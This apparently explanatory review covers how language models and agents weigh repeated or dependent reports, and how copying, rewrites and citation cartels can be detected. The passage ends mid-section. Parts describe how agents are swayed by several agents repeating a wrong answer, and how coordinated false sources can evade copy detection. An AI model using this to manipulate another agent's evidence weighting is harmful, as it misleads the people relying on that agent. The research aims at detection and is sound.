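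In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer from a software tool, a user or both. When the same tool message appeared twice, the models largely discounted the repeat, which is the right way to treat a copy.

When two different messages proposed the same answer, the second added support, but less than it would have alone. On the log-odds scale, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. Independent messages should produce no shortfall. Kawada and Kellis attribute it to the models' general tendency to give too little weight to whatever they already favour when new evidence arrives. The models were therefore not checking whether the messages shared an origin, and they would undercount independent confirmation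 too.

The studies differ in ways that could explain why repetition had a strong effect in one and little effect in the other. Kawada and Kellis repeated a message from a single tool and used problems the models could partly solve themselves. Schuster and colleagues asked about invented facts, so their models had no answer of their own to compare with the repeated one.

An agent that consults other agents may face group pressure when they repeat the same claim. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), several agents argued for the same wrong answer before a model answered a multiple-choice question. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 36.0%, and the other 12 models also made more errors. This shows that models give weight to agreement, but it doesn't show how they treat copied documents, because the agents offered arguments instead.

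People make similar mistakes. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found that many people treat related signals as independent, and that drawing attention to the relationship changes their beliefs considerably. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that readers failed to distinguish between several articles relying on one primary source and several relying on different ones.

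### When a model knows how reports are related

An agent that weighs a group of reports has to find out how they are related and then calculate how strongly they support a claim together. Shao and colleagues tested only the second step, in 2,976 cases with two sources and three reports from each. In the prompt, they told the model which reports shared a source, how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, then asked it to estimate the probability that a claim was true.

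The four commercial models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports have an exact weight of 1.702. Opus 5.5 gave them 1.700, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them 1.702.

The two smaller models made opposite errors. Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When the three reports were fully dependent, and so worth only one, it counted them as 2.9. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports, and in over half of its answers it returned the claim's starting probability. Two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted more than Haiku 5.5, treating three fully dependent reports as 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

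Some of the difference between the commercial models may come from their settings. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned briefly before they answered, while Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had reasoning switched off. Haiku 5.5 could still show some working in its output. When Shao and colleagues later told it not to show any, its average output fell from 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. An agent that has a small model judge its sources quickly could lose accuracy too.

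Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also gave a paraphrase almost the same weight as an exact copy. The prompt identified the original of each paraphrase, so the models didn't have to infer the copying from the wording. In Metales and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't given this information, and it accepted reworded reports more readily than identical ones.

A web page rarely comes with a number for its dependence on other pages. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the numbers and described the dependence in words, as one of four levels. With the numbers, both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had come within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 cases. Without them, Opus 5.5 did so in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the exact answer used information the models no longer had. Opus 5.5 was still fairly close, with a weight of 1.86 for three agreeing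 reports at a dependence of 0.3. It seems a strong model can give a reasonable weight from a rough description of the dependence, provided it also knows which reports share a source.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for overcounting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues did this by telling models to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows how this instruction changed the average squared difference between a model's probability and the exact one. A positive number means the instruction made the model less accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's results were almost identical to Opus 5.5's.

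| Dependence | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku 5.5's weight without the instruction | Change in error, Opus 5.5 | Change in error, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.91 | +0.0440 | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.0230 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | +0.0123 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.91 | 0 | −0.0302 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly exact answers without the instruction, but they followed it in every case and so discarded two of every three reports from each source. When the reports were independent, their typical error rose to 21 percentage points, the same as the rule's. When the reports were fully dependent, the instruction changed nothing, because both models were already counting each source once.

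Haiku 5.5 also followed the instruction closely, but it had more room to improve. Its overcounting caused the largest errors when reports were highly dependent, and the instruction removed nearly all of the error in those cases. When the reports were independent, the instruction made its answers worse.

With independent reports, GPT-6 Luna gave the answer that the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases, and in all but one of these the answer was the same as the starting probability. Its error still fell by 0.0140, because the instruction led it to make more use of the reports. Checking whether a model obeys such an instruction therefore doesn't show whether the instruction helps.

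Shao and colleagues also tried a more careful note, in which they explained that a copy adds nothing but separate original reports from one source may add something, and asked the model to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note never raised a commercial model's average error by more than 0.0002. But it was much weaker than the count-once instruction where Haiku 5.5 needed help, reducing the error with fully dependent reports by 0.0027 rather than 0.0302.

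The right instruction depends on the model and on what the sources have in common. Telling a model to count reprints of one wire story only once helps Haiku 5.5 and doesn't harm Opus 5.5. But if an agent labels ten separate experiments as one source because they come from the same laboratory, the same instruction could discard most of the evidence. An instruction to take a majority vote within each source should lose less evidence, but Shao and colleagues haven't tested it on models.

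### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can take a dependence between reports into account when they know about it. Shao and colleagues' tests don't measure whether the models can discover a hidden dependence, which is a separate skill. A model that can recognise a shared origin may still fail to consider it when weighing the evidence.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical trials, which often produce several publications. In one example, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, they gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then gave it two more publications, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE, and asked which came from an independent study. GPT-5.5 answered correctly all ten times, and did equally well on two other sets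 of publications, about asthma and kidney disease.

In separate conversations, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the original report and the later analysis of the same trial, and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all 15 tests across the three sets. But it correctly registered no new evidence in any of the 45 control tests, which added either an exact repeat or nothing. A later analysis may add useful detail about a trial, but the model was wrong to treat it as a second trial.

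*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap in some of the 13 models it tested. The models chose between conflicting accounts from sources that varied in their past accuracy and in whether their reports rested on independent evidence. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no net effect on its choices.

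Changing whether the evidence was independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' past records completely. These cases had no correct answer, and GPT-6 Sol may have detected the shared evidence but given priority to the records. Still, a newer model isn't necessarily more sensitive to independence when other cues compete with it.

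Kawada and Kellis found an even sharper separation in logic puzzles, where models had to find values that satisfied a set of conditions. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it had to check proposed solutions, but adopted all of them when it had to solve the same puzzles with those solutions in view. All 12 models in this test adopted invalid solutions at least 93% of the time.

An agent that asks a model whether two papers share a trial therefore can't be sure the model will use the answer later. To connect the two steps, Krishna and colleagues tried adding trial identifiers to the publications and telling the models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5 had wrongly credited the same-trial report in four of five tests on each of two further sets of publications, one on HIV treatment and one on lung cancer. With the identifiers and the instruction, it made no such mistakes and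 still credited the independent trials every time.

The same change didn't help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which made the mistake in all five tests of each set with or without it. Ministral 3 8B went from five mistakes to none on lung cancer but gave no usable answers for the same-trial report on HIV. These few tests on a few hand-picked topics can't show how common the mistake is in medicine. The researchers also supplied the trial identifiers themselves and haven't yet tested whether a model can work out the same groups from ordinary publication details.

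## Tracing reports to a common origin

Krishna and colleagues told the models which publications described the same trial, but an agent on the web has to identify these groups itself. It can't tell from the claims alone whether reports share an origin, so it should check the citations first and then compare dates, wording and mistakes. A credit line can immediately show where a story came from, while similar wording or a shared mistake only makes copying more likely.

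### Isolating the claim and following its citations

A page usually contains several claims, and they may have different origins. A news story about a company might take last year's revenue from an official filing and next year's forecast from an interview with an analyst. If a second outlet copies the revenue figure but interviews another analyst, the two stories share an origin for the revenue but not for the forecast. An agent should write down the one claim it is checking and copy the sentence that states it from each page, including any number, date, negation or hedge. Hedges tend to disappear as writers repeat a claim, as Greenberg found in the myositis literature, so two pages can share an origin even if only one includes a hedge.

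The agent then looks for the source each page gives for the claim, which may be a reference, a link, an agency credit or a phrase such as "the ministry said". It opens that source, finds the passage about the claim and repeats the process. It stops when it reaches a document whose writers observed, measured or decided the matter themselves, such as a court ruling, a dataset or an eyewitness account. In Greenberg's network, this process would narrow 242 papers that discussed the claim to ten with data on it.

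Finding the passage is essential because a cited page may not support the claim, as Onweller and colleagues found. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when a research agent writes the citing page. Semantic search finds papers that mention the same treatment and symptom as the claim, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails or study something else.

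An ordinary log of the agent's actions isn't enough to reconstruct a trail. Rasheed and colleagues point out that such logs list searches, retrieved papers and code runs, but not which evidence supports which claim. They propose a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. An agent can use the same structure for tracing if it records the citing page, the cited document, the relevant passage and whether that passage supports the claim. If two trails meet at a document that makes the claim, the reports have a common origin.

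Failing to trace two reports to a common source doesn't prove that they're independent. Bara points out that two datasets can be samples of the same population, and that two documents can depend on a source neither mentions. Some publishers also have a reason to hide where a claim came from, since an agent that favors independent sources will give them more weight if they seem independent.

### When a trail breaks

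Many citation trails break before they reach an origin. The agent should record where and why each one breaks, so that a later search can resume from that point and a reader can see what is missing.

| How the trail ends | What to record |
|---|---|
| The page gives no source | "Origin unknown", with the page's date and exact wording |
| The link is dead or leads to a paywall | The address, title and date of the missing document, and every other page that cites it |
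| The cited document doesn't contain the claim | The mismatch, and the earliest page found that does make the claim |
| The citations lead back to a page already visited | All the pages in the circle, as one group with no known origin |
| The source is anonymous | The page's description of the source, and which reporter or outlet spoke to them |

When citation trails break, an agent should estimate a range for the number of origins rather than count each broken trail as a separate one. Suppose ten pages make a claim. Four trails end at one press release, three end at the same dead link, one ends at the writer's own interview, and two pages give no source. The press release and the interview are two known origins. The missing document and the two unsourced pages might all derive from those two, or each might add another. The claim therefore has between two and five origins, and the agent should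 keep that range until it finds more evidence.

Sometimes a missing document has only moved. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) proposed a "lost and found" that would group near-identical pages from web crawls made at different times. The old and new copies of a page would fall into the same group, where its current address could be found.

### Comparing dates

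Publication dates can rule out one direction of copying, because a page can't have copied another that didn't yet exist. But they can't show that copying took place, since independent reporters also publish within hours of one another when news breaks. The agent needs the date the claim first appeared on each page. Many sites display the date of the latest update instead, which can make an original look newer than its copies.

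The earliest page an agent finds may not be the origin. When Metales and colleagues grouped matching news articles, the earliest article in a group was most often on the site of a news agency such as Reuters, or on a client's site that carried agency copy. But their sample held only about 28% of the source archive, so it must have missed the earliest version of some stories. An agent that reads 30 pages sees a far smaller fraction of the web.

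### Comparing wording

Near-duplicate detection measures how much wording two pages share. It breaks each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words. Suppose one newspaper prints "The mayor said the bridge will close on Monday". With three words per shingle, the sentence has seven shingles, from "the mayor said" and "mayor said the" to "close on Monday". A second newspaper prints "Mayor said the bridge will close on Monday morning", which also has seven shingles, six of them the same.

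The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two combined. The two papers share six of their eight different shingles, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. If a third paper prints "The city plans to shut the bridge from Monday", it conveys much the same news, but its similarity to the first paper is 0.

*On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) used this measure for web pages and added another, containment, which is the fraction of one text's shingles that also appear in the other. Containment is useful when an outlet puts an agency story inside a longer article of its own. If all 300 of the story's shingles are among the article's 1,200, the two texts have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.25, but the containment of the story in the article is 1.

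An agent that has read 30 pages has only 435 pairs to compare, so it can calculate every similarity exactly. A search engine or news archive has too many pairs for that, but it can estimate similarity quickly with a method called MinHash. MinHash assigns a random number to every possible shingle and keeps only the smallest number from each page. Each of the eight different shingles in the first two papers is equally likely to have the smallest number. The papers' smallest numbers match only if that shingle is one of the six they share, so the probability of a match is 6/8, which is their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 64 sets of random numbers and taking the fraction that match gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.06, and requires storing only 64 numbers per page.

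Broder reports that a related version of the method placed 12.3 million of over 30 million web pages in groups of near-copies. Metales and colleagues used MinHash with five-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.6 on their 200,000 news articles, which came from 6,877 outlets. Of these articles, 18.9% matched one at another outlet, and they formed 12,243 copy chains, or sets of reports linked as copies. Most chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved between 11 and 50. An agent that counted outlets would count at least 11 sources for each of those 165 stories.

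Stock text causes most false matches. Broder and colleagues ignored any shingle that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, because nearly all of these were machine-generated and could make unrelated pages look alike. Metales and colleagues removed every line that appeared in at least 20 articles. In their labelled sample, this raised the proportion of matches that reflected real copying or sharing from 82% to 97%, but also lost 7 of the 123 real matches.

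Linking pairs into chains can also group articles that have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. This error was rare in the news sample. Among chains of three or more articles, 5% contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. The error may be more common among pages that combine material from several places, so an agent should compare each page with the suspected original as well as with its nearest match.

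Metales and colleagues also tested whether the detector could still match articles after they had been edited. They edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. The detector still linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 200 articles, the detector missed every rewrite. The median similarity between phi4's rewrites and their originals was only 0.04.

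### Detecting rewrites by their names and figures

A rewrite changes the words of a story but usually keeps its names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones. Metales and colleagues based an entity-novelty test on this difference. For two reports on the same topic, a program lists the people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and quotations in each. The later report's novelty is the fraction of its items that are not in the earlier report. If it has ten items and eight are in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

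The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the test separates rewrites from independent reports. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite has lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Against 100 pairs of independent reports, the AUC was 0.98 for rewrites by phi4 and Llama 3.2 and 0.99 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

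The test did much worse on articles that journalists had reworked from a wire story or press release. It flagged only 11 of the 63 differently worded pairs from the same source (17%). Journalists usually add names and figures, so the median novelty of these articles was 0.57, close to the 0.68 for independent reports. The table shows the percentage of each kind of report that the test flags at different thresholds.

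| Novelty threshold | phi4 rewrites | phi4 rewrites with invented details | Journalists' articles from the same source | Independent reports (wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 47 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 91 | 74 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 86 | 30 | 5 |

Raising the threshold to 0.5 nearly doubles the share of journalists' articles that the test detects, but the test still misses 70% of them and wrongly merges more independent reports. Jaccard similarity ranked the pairs better for these articles, with an AUC of 0.90 against about 0.6 for the entity-novelty test, because some journalists keep long passages of the original. But every pair had a similarity below 0.2, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.6 would have missed them all. An agent could treat a few long shared passages as a reason to look for a press release, even if the articles are otherwise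 quite different.

The test also compares items such as names rather than statements. "The minister confirmed the sale" and "the minister denied the sale" contain the same names, so an agent could mistake a contradiction for a copy unless it has recorded what each page asserts.

Even a low miss rate matters, because each missed copy looks like a new origin. If a detector catches each copy with 92% probability and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies. In practice, the misses were more concentrated. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the entity-novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites, all from just three articles. When the rewrites included invented details, the test missed 20% of them, with at least one miss for half the articles.

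### When similar wording points the wrong way

The entity-novelty test works only if a report's content contains some trace of its origin. Bara tested how a text-based deduplicator behaves when reports with a common origin are worded differently, or reports with separate origins are worded alike. As in the earlier experiment, a model estimated the revenue of fictional companies from short memos. Each group of four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. Bara then replaced the explanation in every report with stock text, either similar or dissimilar across the group, but kept the revenue estimates.

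The deduplicator converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and clustered reports with similar numbers. An ideal deduplicator would produce three more clusters when the number of memos rose from one to four, and no more when the wording changed from similar to dissimilar. This one produced only 0.040 more clusters for the additional memos, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but 1.425 more for the change in wording.

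Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. At the threshold Bara had chosen on separate data, the deduplicator merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had dissimilar wording. At every other threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

Bara designed the stock text to contain no clue to its memo, so the experiment doesn't show how often wording misleads a deduplicator on ordinary pages.

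### Why a shared mistake is evidence of copying

Two careful sources will often agree on a correct fact independently, because there is only one correct answer. There are usually many wrong answers, so two sources that make separate mistakes will rarely make the same one. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this difference to detect copying by comparing the facts that sources give, without comparing their wording.

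The method compares two sources on many items, such as who wrote each of several books. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time and each item has 50 equally likely false values. Suppose a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source and finds the rest itself.

If two independent sources each give the true value 80% of the time, the probability that both give it for a particular item is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If one source instead copies 80% of its values from the other and finds the rest separately, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.768, because a copied value is true whenever the original is. This is only 1.2 times the probability for independent sources, so agreement on a true value is weak evidence of copying.

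Two independent sources share an error only if both are wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2, and the second happens to choose the same false value as the first, with probability 1/50. The probability of a shared error is then 0.0008. If one source copies the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0008, or about 0.16. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 200.

| What the two sources give for an item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
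|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0008 | 0.160 | × 200 |
| Different values | 0.359 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one of two sources copied the other. If they agree on ten items and all ten values are true, the probability of copying rises to 61%. If nine are true and one is false, it rises to 99.6%. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five, so about three disagreements would cancel one shared error.

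An agent can apply the same reasoning to two web pages by comparing their misspelled names, wrong dates and faulty references. But the factor of 200 assumes that every false value is equally likely, as *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) also assumes. Many mistakes have a common cause. If half of all sources that are wrong give the same out-of-date figure, sharing that mistake is much less surprising. Dong and colleagues correct for this by replacing 1/50 with the probability that two wrong sources will agree. In this example that probability is about 0.26, which lowers the factor to about 16. If an item has only one possible wrong answer, as in a yes-or-no question, the factor is 4.2.

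The agent can also make two pages appear to share a mistake by misreading both in the same way. The model in Bara's experiment often repeated its errors when it reread a memo, and an agent's model might misread the same awkward table on two sites. The agent should therefore confirm that an apparent mistake is on both pages before treating it as evidence of copying.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes becomes ineffective when the copied source is accurate, because its copiers have few mistakes to repeat. An agent that finds no shared errors between two pages therefore can't conclude that they are independent.

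### Which source copied the other

Shared errors show that two sources are related, but not which one copied the other. Dates may show which. If they don't, the agent can compare the accuracy of the shared values with each source's overall accuracy, since copied values should be about as accurate as the source they came from.

Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60%, with the same copying rate and number of false values as before. Each shared truth is 1.4 times as likely if B copied A as if A copied B, because A has more truths to copy. Each shared error is four times as likely if A copied B. The evidence therefore favours B as the copier by about 5 to 1 if the two sources share nine truths and one error, but favours A by about 33 to 1 if they share six truths and four errors.

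Some sources copy only part of their content. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes comparing a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest. A large difference suggests that it copied the shared items. For example, a local paper might be very reliable on council meetings but repeat a poor wire service's errors in its foreign news.

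Two sources may also share errors because both copied a third. Dong and colleagues found that their formula could still identify such sources as dependent, even though it assumes that one copied the other directly. An agent that only needs to count a claim's origins can group the two without deciding who copied whom.

### Estimating truth and copying together

To recognise a shared error, an agent has to know which values are false. But to decide which values are false, it has to know which sources copied, or the copies will outvote the truth. Dong and colleagues deal with this by estimating each in turn. Their example has five sources that give the workplaces of five computer scientists:

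| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
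| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 gives the correct workplace for everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own. A simple majority vote gives the wrong workplace for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

In the first round, the true values are still unknown, so the method allows for each value being true or false. It puts the probability of copying at 0.99 for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5, and at 0.87 for sources 1 and 2, which agree on three of the five scientists. It then counts the first source in a group as a full vote and weights each later one by the probability that it found the value independently. For Halevy, the three votes for Washington shrink to 1.24 and the two for Google to 1.3, so Google wins.

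In the second round, the method treats the winning values as true. Sources 1 and 2 now seem to share only true values, so the probability that one copied the other falls to 0.18, and their combined vote for Google rises to 1.85. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share several values that now count as errors, so the method still treats them as copies. The method now has the right workplace for everyone except Carey, for whom BEA's discounted vote of 1.25 still beats the single votes for UC Irvine and AT&T.

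To correct this last mistake, Dong and colleagues also estimate each source's accuracy and give more accurate sources more weight. Source 1 gains weight because it is right about the other four scientists, and from the fourth round on the method chooses UC Irvine. After 11 rounds, it puts source 1's accuracy at 0.97 and source 3's at 0.40, close to their true values of 1 and 0.4. This version doesn't always settle on an answer, because a change in which values seem true can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which can change the values back. The researchers stop the calculation when this happens, and an agent should report that the question remains open.

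Researchers tested whether discounting copied listings helps identify a book's authors, using 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores that often disagreed. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote gave the correct authors for 71% of them. Weighting the bookstores by accuracy gave 79%, discounting copies gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. Bookstores that others often copied weren't especially reliable. A vote among only the ten most copied was right for 58% of the books.

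Weighting sources by accuracy can work worse than a simple vote if the agent ignores copying, as it did in a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers. Copies agree with one another, so they seem accurate and gain even more weight. An agent should therefore check for copying before it uses agreement among sources to judge their reliability.

### When most sources share the error

If most of the sources repeat an error, the method may classify the error as true. The evidence of copying then almost disappears. Five shared errors would normally multiply the odds of copying by more than 300 billion, but if the agent mistakes them for truths, they multiply the odds by only 2.5. The few sources that are right will also seem unreliable because they disagree with the majority.

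To make this less likely, Dong and colleagues account for copying from the first round onward. In simulations with ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them, the method generally did about as well as it would have without the copiers, even though the related sources outnumbered the others. It failed when the independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, because they rarely agreed on anything. This gave the copied values a slight lead, and the copiers gradually came to seem more accurate until their values were chosen. Adding more independent sources solved the problem. The method can therefore work when related sources are the majority, but it needs enough sources outside that group that agree on the truth.

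Publishers who want to spread a false value can also make their copying harder to detect. The researchers added false sources to a simulation with 25 others, only five of them independent. When the false sources copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't get a single false value accepted. When they copied only half of their other values and chose the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their other values from a source that was right about everything else. However, getting five false values accepted took more than 700 sources of this last type, because each additional falsehood gave the method another shared error to detect. Sources that coordinate on a false claim without copying the rest of their content are even harder to detect.

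An agent can also check some of the values itself, an option the simulations didn't include. If forty pages give the same wrong revenue and the agent finds the right figure in the official filing, it can treat the shared figure as an error, however many pages repeat it. Checking a few unusual details this way can expose the copying, and the agent can then discount the same pages on claims it can't check.

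## Finding groups that cite each other more than their field explains

Sources can inflate one another's standing without copying anything. Two laboratories might report different data in different words and still agree to cite each other's papers. An agent that compared their dates, wording and mistakes would correctly treat them as independent sources. But if it took a high citation count as a sign that other researchers accept a finding, the exchange would mislead it. To detect the exchange, the agent has to compare the number of citations between the two laboratories with the number expected in their field without such an agreement.

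### What separates a cartel from a close-knit field

Franck introduced the idea of a citation cartel in a 1999 essay about editors and journals working together for mutual benefit. *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks* (Fister, Fister and Perc, 2016) extended it to authors, defining a cartel as a group of authors who cite each other disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject.

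Network scientists call a group a community if its members have many more links with each other than with outsiders, and almost every research field is a community in this sense. Myositis researchers cite each other far more than they cite astronomers, but that only shows that they study myositis. It is more useful to compare a group of myositis researchers with other myositis researchers.

Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, tested whether dense citation is enough to identify a cartel. They ran three standard community-detection algorithms on a network of journals and compared the resulting communities with known cases, groups of journals that *Journal Citation Reports*, an annual ranking now published by the data company Clarivate, had suppressed for exchanging too many citations. None of the communities matched a suppressed group,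 even when the researchers set the algorithms to find very small communities.

Fister and colleagues suggested flagging two authors if each has cited the other at least a fixed number of times. This rule easily found cartels in an artificial network, but two prolific authors in a large field may reach the threshold without colluding, while two authors with few papers may trade most of their citations and stay below it. Fister and colleagues also mention using the share of an author's citations instead, which accounts for how much each author publishes but not for how many other people work on the subject.

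Even a good algorithm can only identify possible cartels. Iztok Fister Jr. told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct, that experts would still have to read the papers before calling any group a cartel. In Fister's experience, cartels usually involve only two or three journals, fewer authors than a healthy field would have, or journals that share many editors.

### How many citations a field explains

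Kojaku and colleagues built an algorithm called CIDRE (short for "citation donors and recipients") to find journals that raise one another's impact factors. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations received that year by its papers from the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. CIDRE therefore counts only citations to papers from the previous two years.

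It compares these counts with a null model, a statistical estimate of how often journals would cite each other without collusion. The model first sorts journals into blocks, which roughly correspond to research fields, based on which journals they cite and which cite them. It then spreads each field's citations among its journals in proportion to how many each one gives and receives.

Suppose journal A gives 400 citations in a year and journal B receives 500, in a field with 20,000 citations that all stay inside the field. B receives 2.5% of the field's citations, so it should receive about 2.5% of A's:

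expected citations from A to B = 400 × 500 / 20,000 = 10

If A cited B 80 times, that would be eight times the expected number. CIDRE assumes citation counts due to chance follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for how often separate events happen when only their average rate is known. With an average of 10, the probability of 80 or more citations is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The same 80 citations would be unremarkable between larger journals. If A gave 2,000 citations and B received 800, the model would predict 80.

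The field matters as much as the size. If the model left out fields and spread A's citations over all of science, with say 2 million citations, the expected number from A to B would be only 0.1. The 10 citations that the field fully explains would then look like a hundredfold excess. If A and B belong to different fields, the model multiplies the expected number by the share of citations that cross between them. For example, if each field gives and receives 20,000 citations but only 400 go from A's field to B's, the expected number falls from 10 to 0.2, so 10 citations would be surprising.

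CIDRE raises any expected number below 1 to 1. Otherwise, a single citation between two distant journals could count as excessive.

A large network has so many pairs of journals that some will exceed any ordinary threshold by chance. If CIDRE tested 100,000 normal pairs at the 1% level, it could flag up to 1,000 of them. It therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold when few pairs stand out. If 100 of 10,000 pairs passed, each would need to have a probability of at most 0.0001 of getting at least as many citations as it did by chance. A pair expected to have 10 citations would need at least 25 to pass, so 80 is easily enough.

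CIDRE also requires that more than half of A's citations to B go to papers from the previous two years. This focuses the test on citations that affect the impact factor.

The Poisson model is weak here because citations often arrive in batches. One long review can give a journal a hundred citations at once, which the model counts as a hundred separate events. A tiny probability under the model therefore rules out citations arriving independently and at random, but not an innocent explanation.

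### From suspicious pairs to a group

CIDRE next discards every link that isn't excessive and gives each journal two scores. The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing citations that are excessive citations to other journals in the group. The recipient score is the share of its incoming citations that are excessive citations from those journals. A journal stays in the group if either score is at least 15%.

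In the example, A's donor score is 80/400, or 20%, and B's recipient score is 80/500, or 16%. Suppose a third journal, C, also gives 400 citations and sends 30 of them to B. That is well above the 10 expected, so the link counts as excessive. B's recipient score rises to 22%, but C's donor score is only 7.5%.

CIDRE starts with every journal in the network and removes those with two low scores. It removes C, which lowers B's score from 22% back to 16%. A and B both stay, so the pruning stops. CIDRE then splits the remaining journals into connected groups and keeps a group if its members exchanged at least 50 citations. A and B exchanged 80, so CIDRE keeps their group.

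Removing one journal can eliminate a whole group. If the threshold were 17%, B would be removed after C, leaving A with no journal to give excessive citations to. Kojaku and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually and inspecting the groups that remain longest. They chose 15% because every recipient journal that *Journal Citation Reports* had suppressed for exchanging citations received at least that share from its donors.

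### How many known cases CIDRE found

The researchers applied CIDRE to Microsoft Academic Graph, a database with about 232 million papers from 48,821 journals. They built a separate network for each year and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, with an average of four journals each.

*Journal Citation Reports* had suppressed 46 pairs of journals for excessive citations between them. Some pairs had a journal in common, so the researchers merged them into 22 groups. They counted a group as found if at least two of its journals were in the same CIDRE group and made up at least half of it.

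CIDRE found 11 of the 22 groups by the year of their suppression. It found ten groups before *Journal Citation Reports* did, and seven in several earlier years. It found none more than a year after suppression, which suggests that the journals had stopped citing each other so heavily.

The missed groups had exchanged far fewer citations, at least according to the database. For three of them, the database had no citations from the donor journals to the others in the three years before suppression. In another case, the suspicious citations came from two papers that journals later retracted, and the database left them out. When the researchers put them back, CIDRE found the group. So a database that drops retracted papers can remove evidence of a cartel.

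This comparison measures how many known cases CIDRE finds, but not how many of its other flags are false alarms. *Journal Citation Reports* doesn't publish its exact method, and a journal it never suppressed may still have traded citations.

### What else CIDRE flagged

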